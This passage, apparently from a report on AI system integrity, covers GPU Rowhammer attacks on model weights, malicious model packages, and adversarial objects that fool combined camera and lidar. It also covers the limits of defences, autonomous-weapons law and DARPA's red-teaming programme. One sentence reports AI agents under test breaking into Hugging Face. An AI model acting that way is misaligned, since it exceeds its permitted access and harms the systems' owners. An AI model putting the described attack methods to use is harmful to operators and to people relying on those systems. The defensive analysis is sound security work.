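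The experiment depended on favourable conditions. The attacker shared the graphics card with the victim, error correction was off, and the memory manager immediately reused any memory the attacker released. None of the eight flips fell in the right place to do the same damage to 32-bit weights. The researchers also found no flips in an A100 data-centre processor or an RTX 3080 laptop card.

An operator would soon notice a classifier that is almost always wrong, so GPUHammer is better suited to disabling a system than to secretly letting one threat through. A later attack, described in *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), gave the intruder much more control. It used bit flips to corrupt the card's page tables, which determine what memory each program can use, and this let the intruder's program read and change everything in the card's memory.

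They then altered one branching instruction in a standard mathematical library while it was in that memory. The accuracy of image classifiers fell from as much as 80% to 0%. The weights were intact, so checking them would have found nothing wrong. They also copied secret keys and a language model's weights, then gained full control of the host computer. An intruder with that control could also alter inputs and outputs.

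### The limits of error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. On cards such as the A6000, it can correct one flipped bit in a block of 16 bytes and detect two, which was enough to stop GPUHammer. In tests by Lin and colleagues, turning error correction on slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%. It also takes up about 6% of the card's memory. For these reasons, many operators leave it off. GPUBreach reports that two cloud providers rented out such cards with error correction off by default.

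NVIDIA recommends error correction as a defence against Rowhammer, but a newer attack can overcome it. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) read the attacking rows more intensively and, with error correction off, produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA models, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With so many flips, some fell in the same block. The researchers found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three.

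Three flipped bits in a block can be worse than two, because they may leave the data one bit away from a different valid pattern. The error correction then changes that bit and passes on the wrong data without an alarm.

When the researchers turned error correction on, the A6000 had an error it couldn't correct about once an hour. Each of these errors stops all the programs on the card until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud data centre. An attacker who could start again after every reset might keep the card out of use for up to a quarter of the time. The researchers also gained unauthorised control of the card's memory despite error correction, partly because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an error.

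Error correction is still worth using, because it repairs most bit flips and turns many of the rest into visible crashes. But an operator can't assume that the weights on a card with error correction are correct.

How many systems are exposed depends on the type of memory they use. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers tested 25 graphics cards with GDDR6 memory, the type in the A6000, and found most vulnerable. They couldn't compromise newer cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7. The largest AI data centres mostly use processors with high-bandwidth memory, and the GPUBreach researchers knew of no successful attack on it. The evidence therefore mainly concerns workstations and the cheaper cards that cloud providers rent out.

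### Model files and software packages

Many organisations download models that somebody else has trained. Some file formats store the model's weights together with instructions for rebuilding the model, and the computer carries out these instructions when it loads the file. An attacker can add instructions that install malware. The model may still be accurate, so testing its accuracy wouldn't reveal the attack, and the malware would already be running before the test began.

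Formats such as safetensors avoid this danger by storing only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. A safetensors file can still contain a backdoored model, because the format can't verify that the numbers are the right ones. The site that hosts the file may also be insecure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a widely used model repository.

Attackers can also tamper with the software around a model. LiteLLM is a software package that passes requests from a company's programs to AI models and returns the answers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that on 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of the package on PyPI, the main public source of packages for the Python programming language. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes.

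The malicious versions searched for passwords, access keys and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's. LiteLLM doesn't report that the malware altered any model's answers. But it ran inside software that handles the questions and answers, so similar malware could change a verdict without altering the model.

LiteLLM's heads, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner the company ran on its own software before each release. Someone had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM automatically used whichever version was available. The scanner ran in the same environment as the release tools, where it could read the long-lived passwords for publishing new versions. Trivy probably gave the attackers these passwords, which let them publish malware under LiteLLM's name.

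Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made installation were not affected, because it specified an exact, older version of the package. This practice, called pinning, stops malicious updates from installing automatically. It also delays security fixes, and a company that pins a malicious version will keep reinstalling it.

Some attackers disguise malware as popular AI products. TechCentral (2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky detected more than 15,000 different malicious files posing as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini software in the first five months of 2026. Attackers evidently expect people to install AI software without checking where it came from. Kaspersky sells protection against such files, and its figure doesn't measure how many computers they infected.

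### What each integrity defence stops

No single defence covers the whole path from sensor to decision.

| Defence | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Unnoticed changes after signing | Changes before signing, or by someone with the key |
| Encryption in transit | Reading or altering data between two computers | Malware on either computer |
| Verified start-up | Altered system software that loads when the computer starts | Malware that enters later through a flaw in approved software |
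| Integrity checks | Changes to the files or memory that they cover | Changes elsewhere, or between checks |
| Isolation | Spread from one program or computer to another | False answers from the part already under attack |

A digital signature on each scan would expose the tampering that Mirsky and colleagues carried out. If malware changed the image after the scanner had signed it, the signature check in the radiologist's software would fail. The standard file format for medical scans already supports signatures, but the researchers had never seen a hospital use them. Signatures help only if the viewing software checks them and refuses to treat an unsigned scan as authentic.

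A software signature is useful only if the signing key is safer than the publishing password. The attackers who targeted LiteLLM probably used stolen credentials, so PyPI had no obvious reason to reject their upload. A separate signature could have helped customers spot the fake, unless the attackers had stolen the signing key too. LiteLLM has since started signing its ready-made installations. It has also started replacing permanent publishing passwords with short-lived ones, which are less useful to a thief, and plans to wait before adopting new versions of other people's packages. A one-day wait would have avoided a malicious package that was available for 40 minutes.

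Encryption in transit would have protected the scans from a device on the hospital network if the hospital had set it up properly. It wouldn't protect them on the central server or the radiologist's computer, which both have to decrypt the scans to use them. Mirsky and colleagues therefore also recommend keeping the software on those computers up to date.

Verified start-up checks each piece of software as the computer loads it. A small program built into the hardware checks the signature of the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on until the operating system is running. Malware that has replaced part of the operating system fails the check. But these checks can't detect an unknown flaw in correctly signed software, and they end once everything has loaded, so they won't detect a bit that flips an hour later.

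An integrity check often compares a file's cryptographic hash with a recorded value. Checking a model's weights when the computer loads them would detect a replaced file but miss GPUHammer's change, which affects only the copy in memory. Repeated checks of that copy could find the flipped bit, but they would give the graphics card extra work. They would still miss GPUBreach's change to the mathematical library unless they also covered the program code.

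An operator can instead test the system regularly with inputs whose correct labels are known. Suppose the operator picks ten pictures that the uncorrupted model labels correctly. A model that a bit flip has reduced to guessing among 1,000 classes would almost certainly fail on the first picture. A change that affects only 1% of inputs would probably go unnoticed, because the chance that it affects none of the ten pictures is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. A backdoor could pass a much longer test. Malware that recognises the test pictures could also supply the expected answers.

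Isolation can prevent some attacks. GPUHammer works only if the attacker's and victim's data are in the same section of memory, so giving each customer a separate card or a separate part of the memory stops it from damaging another customer's model. NVIDIA offers such partitions on some processors. But isolation also prevents one customer from using memory that another has left idle.

Computers can also restrict which parts of the main memory a graphics card may access. According to Tom's Hardware, this blocks the route that two related Rowhammer attacks used to reach the rest of the computer. It didn't stop GPUBreach, which corrupted data that the card was allowed to change and that the card's control software on the main processor trusted. That software then made the unauthorised changes.

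Isolation also helps when companies build and run AI software. LiteLLM is separating its tests, security scans and publishing tools so that a compromised scanner can no longer read publishing passwords. A security researcher at Kaspersky told TechCentral that companies can run AI programs in a closed environment with limited internet access, which makes it harder for malware to send out stolen data.

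Even in a closed environment, malware can falsify the answers a recognition system sends out, and it needs no other access to do so. To detect this, the operator needs to compare the answers with those from an outside source, such as a second system on a separate computer that receives its own copy of the input directly from the sensor. A human reviewer who sees only an altered scan has no better evidence than the model had.

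## Combining defences, and the case of autonomous weapons

None of these defences stops every attack, so operators use several at once. A combination works best when its parts fail on different inputs. It adds little if one altered object, file or image can defeat every part, and an attacker who knows about the combination will look for such an input. An input that defeats every part is especially dangerous in weapons that choose their own targets, because thousands of copies may have the same weakness.

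### When layers fail together

Suppose an attacker can get a threat past each of three detectors 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three miss the threat with a probability of

$$0.2^3 = 0.008,$$

or 0.8%. If the detectors always fail on the same threats, all three miss 20% of them, and the second and third detectors add nothing.

The result also depends on how the operator combines the answers. The table assumes that each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs.

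| When the system raises an alarm | Threats missed if failures are independent | Threats missed if failures coincide | False alarms if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any detector flags the input | 0.8% | 20% | 3.0% |
| At least two flag it | 10.4% | 20% | 0.03% |
| All three flag it | 48.8% | 20% | 0.0001% |

A system that acts only when all three detectors agree is easier to evade than a single detector, because the attacker has to fool only one of the three.

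Real detectors usually fall between these extremes. Let $s$ be the share of threats that fool all three detectors through a common weakness, and let $p$ be the chance that each one independently misses any other threat. The chance that all three fail is then

$$s + (1-s)\,p^3.$$

If each detector still misses 20% of threats but 5% of threats exploit their shared weakness, 5.4% of threats get past all three. That is almost seven times the rate if their failures were independent. Adding more detectors with the same weakness cannot bring the rate below 5%, so replacing one of the three with a very different detector would help more than adding a fourth of the same kind.

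An ensemble, a group of models that classify the same input and combine their answers, often has such a common weakness because attacks transfer between models, as they did to the twelve combined networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tested. An attacker who has the weights of all $K$ models can search for one input that fools them together:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} \sum_{k=1}^{K} L(\theta_k, x', y).$$

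In 2017 Warren He and colleagues tested three combined defences, including one that joined three detectors other researchers had designed separately. Adaptive attacks defeated all three with only small changes to the pictures. An ensemble is still somewhat harder for an outsider to fool, because the attack has to transfer to enough of its models, but it needs several times as much computation as a single model.

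### Cameras combined with lidar and radar

Sensors that measure different things should fail more independently than models that process the same image. A sticker, for example, can fool a camera but hardly changes the shape a lidar measures. Many self-driving cars therefore use sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, point out that this protects a car only if at least one sensor still gives the right answer.

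The researchers looked for an object that would fool both a camera and a lidar. They started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, moved points on its surface by up to 2 cm, and calculated how the new shape would appear to each sensor. They then used a gradient search to find shapes that both detectors missed. They had full knowledge of the detection software, which came from two open-source driving systems.

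In tests on 100 recorded road scenes, both detectors missed the altered objects more than 91% of the time. Random dents of a similar size in a traffic cone worked only 8% of the time, so the success came from the design of the shape. Objects designed for one combination of detectors evaded other combinations about 75% of the time.

The researchers also 3D-printed some of the objects. A lidar on a real car detected an ordinary 75 cm box in 84 of 99 frames, but an adversarial cube of the same size in only 1 of 108. On a scale model of a road, a system using both a camera and lidar missed a small printed adversarial cone at 18 of 20 positions and an ordinary cone at only one. In a driving simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one.

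These results show that one object can defeat two kinds of sensor, although nobody in the study drove a car with both sensors towards a full-size cone. The tested systems used fixed rules to combine the sensors' results, so the study doesn't show how well the attack works when a neural network combines them.

An attacker can defeat fusion by tampering with only the lidar data, if the false data agree with the camera. A camera shows a car's direction well but its distance poorly, so the car could be anywhere in a wedge of space, called a frustum, that widens with distance from the lens. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) introduces an attack that puts false lidar points inside this wedge. Both sensors then show a car in the same direction, but the lidar gives the wrong distance. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports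 that this attack worked against all eight perception algorithms tested, some of which used both sensors. It also describes a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar together.

Sensor fusion can fail even when only one sensor is attacked. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems that combine a camera with radar by altering recorded data from one sensor at a time, using eight attacks on the camera and three on the radar. The camera attacks blurred or distorted the picture, simulating, for example, an extra lens or sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser. Even moderate camera attacks made object detection and distance estimates much worse, although the radar data was accurate. Radar attacks had smaller effects.

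This is probably because these systems rely mainly on the camera's detailed picture and use the sparse radar points to refine it. How well a second sensor works as a backup therefore depends on how much the software uses it. The attacks in this study were simulations, and most of the camera attacks were simple blurs, so attacks designed for a particular system could do more damage.

Fusion still makes many attacks harder. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, calls it a major challenge to find one method that works on both camera and lidar. Using a separate method for each sensor makes an attack more complicated and expensive, and Cao and colleagues add that the attacker would have to synchronise the methods precisely.

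### Limits on attempts, monitoring and safe fallback

Limiting attempts makes it harder for an attacker to learn by trial and error. In the earlier malware example, an attacker whose variants each had a 5% chance of passing needed about 60 attempts to be fairly sure of success. A service that blocks an account after three rejected files would allow too few, but an attacker with 20 accounts would still get 60. A limit gives no protection against an army that has captured an enemy drone and can test patches on it as often as it likes.

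Monitoring means looking for signs of an attack while the system is running. For driving systems, Zhou and colleagues suggest checking whether the sensors agree and giving less weight to one that seems unreliable. But sensors also disagree in normal use, because of rain, dirt or an object that only one of them can detect. If a car compared its sensors ten times a second and they disagreed by chance once in 10,000 comparisons, it would get a false warning about every 17 minutes. Requiring several disagreements in a row would reduce these warnings but give an attack more time to work. The check would also miss an attack that keeps the sensors consistent, such as false lidar points inside the frustum.

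A system that detects a problem needs something safe to do next. A car might brake, a malware scanner might hold a file back, and a weapon might hold its fire. Cao and colleagues give two reasons why emergency braking is an imperfect fallback. In a study they cite, the automatic brakes on popular cars failed to prevent a crash 60% of the time, and a car that does stop may be hit from behind. An attacker can also trigger the fallback on purpose. If a missile defence system holds its fire whenever its sensors disagree, an enemy only needs to make them disagree before launching a missile.

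### Human review

Most adversarial changes don't mislead people, so human reviewers can catch many of a model's errors. A reviewer can therefore be a very different kind of detector that shares few of the model's failures.

That advantage disappears if the attacker has changed the evidence. In the CT-GAN study, altered scans misled both radiologists and an AI model, so a second radiologist reviewing the same file adds little. A fresh scan would add much more. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only the label "enemy tank" and a confidence score can't correct a wrong label.

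Reviewers also need enough time to disagree. If a system proposes 100 targets an hour to one person, that person has 36 seconds for each. At a 2026 exercise in Morocco, a US Army officer told CBS News (2026) that AI had helped make a decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person still approved the target, but CBS News doesn't report how much of the three minutes that person spent checking it.

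Human review can add little protection when it is hurried. In 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew members after the system classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. The operators had about a minute to decide and accepted the classification. No attacker caused the error, but the operators would have been in the same position if one had.

### The law on autonomous weapons

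An autonomous weapon usually means one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The officer in Morocco told CBS News that systems able to fire without human approval already exist, but wouldn't say whether anyone has used them in real operations. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, describes a demonstration in California by the company Scout AI. After a person entered a command, AI models planned the mission, found an unarmed truck and destroyed it with an explosive drone, without human intervention.

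The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires armies to distinguish between civilians and combatants at all times, and to direct attacks only at military targets. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. The protocol also forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, so a system that correctly labels someone "soldier" may not have enough information to attack lawfully. An attack on a military target may also be unlawful if it would cause excessive harm to civilians nearby.

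Article 36 of the protocol requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. States carry out these reviews themselves and don't have to publish them. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it accepts the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and it reviews new weapons under its own rules.

A review based only on accuracy on unaltered inputs would miss most of the problems in this debate. The law of war allows camouflage and decoys, so a printed pattern that hides a tank from a drone is probably as lawful as a camouflage net, and reviewers should expect opponents to use such patterns. Retraining a weapon's recognition model can also change how it behaves under attack, which is a good reason to repeat the review after every major update.

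### Fewer errors on average, or many at once

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known argument that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait for better information where a frightened soldier might shoot. It also doesn't act out of anger or revenge, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin cites a US Army survey from the war in Iraq in which about 10% of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. He claims that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than people do, though not perfectly.

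Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, accepts that machines might perform better than humans most of the time. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he objects to how they fail the rest of the time. Identical machines tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas soldiers differ enough that one soldier's mistake usually isn't repeated by the others. An enemy who finds the machines' mistake by hacking or deception can cause it repeatedly before anyone intervenes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, is also concerned about weapons whose effects nobody can predict well enough.

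An invented example shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose an army makes 1,000 decisions about whether to attack. Soldiers would get 2% of them wrong, which is 20 errors. Machines would get only 0.5% wrong in ordinary conditions, or 5 errors, but there is a probability $q$ that an enemy finds a flaw that makes all 1,000 decisions wrong. The machines then make more errors on average if

$$5(1-q) + 1000q > 20,$$

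which is true once $q$ exceeds about 1.5%. If the army could detect the problem and stop the machines after 50 errors, $q$ would have to exceed 33%. Whether the machines are safer therefore depends less on their ordinary accuracy than on how likely an attack is to succeed and how quickly someone can stop them.

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that human errors can also have a common cause. False intelligence can send many crews to the wrong place, and in the Kosovo war of 1999 NATO pilots bombed some of the decoys that Serbian forces had built. Developers can correct a software flaw in every machine at once, which is impossible with soldiers. They can also program a weapon to hold its fire when it is unsure. Arkin himself has supported a moratorium until the machines meet the legal standard.

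Critics answer that developers can correct a flaw only after somebody has noticed it, and an enemy who finds one could keep it secret until an important battle. A weapon designed to hold its fire when unsure may still fire, since networks are often very confident in their errors on adversarial examples. People are harder to deceive all at once, and some of them may refuse an order that looks wrong.

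The disagreement is smaller for some uses than for others. A ship's missile defence fires at targets with few civilians nearby, and the crew can switch it off. Weapons that search for people in a city give an attacker many more chances to cause serious harm. In 2021 the ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects are too unpredictable. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the type of target, the area and duration of use, and the number of attacks, and said people should be able to intervene. Limits on area, duration and number of attacks would also reduce the damage from a shared flaw, as the limit of 50 errors does in the example.

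### Official policy

US policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This judgment can come before the attack, when a commander decides where and how to use the weapon. The directive also requires realistic tests, including against opponents who adapt. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. These rules address the right problem, but their value depends on whether testers can attack a system as well as a real enemy could.

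The policy has also led to a dispute with the AI developer Anthropic. CBS News reports that the company asked for guarantees that the military wouldn't use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but Claude still helped operators search battlefield data in the Morocco exercise.

No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution calling for further talks. Governments are also negotiating in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's members asked a group of experts to finish its work by their review conference in late 2026. They generally decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a binding agreement.

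### DARPA's test programme

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is trying to measure how vulnerable such systems are through its programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). The programme description, *SABER*, says researchers had shown that attackers could poison training data, fool models with patches and steal models, but had not demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. The risks to AI systems on the battlefield therefore remained largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that most demonstrations had taken place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model.

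*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes a programme that will build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and let it attack systems that the military could deploy within one to three years. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, also gives the plan for two series of field tests.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
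| Task | drive across terrain to a destination | complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Sensors | cameras, thermal, GPS, lidar and radar | cameras, possibly thermal |
| Red team's aim | lower the average speed | make the mission fail |

The drone has to continue its mission when the enemy jams its radio link, so humans can't review its decisions just when the enemy is most active. The red team may combine printed patches, hacking and electronic interference. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the team must consider several sensors at once, and that its knowledge of the target will range from white-box access to almost none. This should make the tests more informative than attacks on a single model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian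 said that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and software around it.

Bastian scores the red team with

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}.$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower $P$ means a more damaging attack. $T$ and $C$ measure the time and money needed to prepare the attack, and the three weights $\theta$ sum to one. The goal is a 40% increase in $R$ by the fourth experiment in each series.

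A higher score doesn't always mean the attacks do more damage. Suppose the weights are equal, the vehicle keeps 80% of its speed in the first experiment ($P = 0.8$), and $T$ and $C$ are both 1. If better tools reduce $T$ and $C$ to 0.6, $R$ rises by 40% although the vehicle is no slower. Cheaper and faster attacks do matter in a war, but anyone who wants to know how well the vehicle resists them needs to see $P$ separately.

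DARPA awarded at least two contracts in February 2026. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists one worth up to $4.7 million that Lockheed Martin won against 50 other bids. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a third contract, worth $4 million, to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

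No test results appear to be public as of early October 2026, which is unsurprising given the schedule. The plan allows four months of preparation, then nine months for the ground vehicle and nine for the drone. If the schedule began with Lockheed Martin's contract on 1 February 2026, the ground tests would run from June 2026 to February 2027, and only two of the four experiments would be over by now. DARPA expected the first to provide little more than a baseline.

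### What public silence can show

Even finished tests may never become public. SABER is a Secret programme, and DARPA must review and approve anything its contractors want to publish. Armies have reason to hide a weakness in their own weapons or a successful way to attack someone else's. An army whose drone misses a tank because of an adversarial patch may not know it was attacked, since dust can cause a similar miss.

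The lack of public examples is weak evidence that no adversarial attack has defeated a military recognition system, because a successful attack might not become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an army has already defeated an enemy's system this way. If such attacks became public 90% of the time, the lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 9%. If they became public only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 47%. Secrecy around military systems makes the second case more realistic.

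The same lack of reports also doesn't show that attacks work on the battlefield. Patches that succeeded on screen often failed on real cars, and an army may find it easier to jam a drone or shoot it down than to design a pattern for a model it has never seen. DARPA said that nobody had demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, but this describes a lack of tests and doesn't show that the weapons are either safe or easy to fool.
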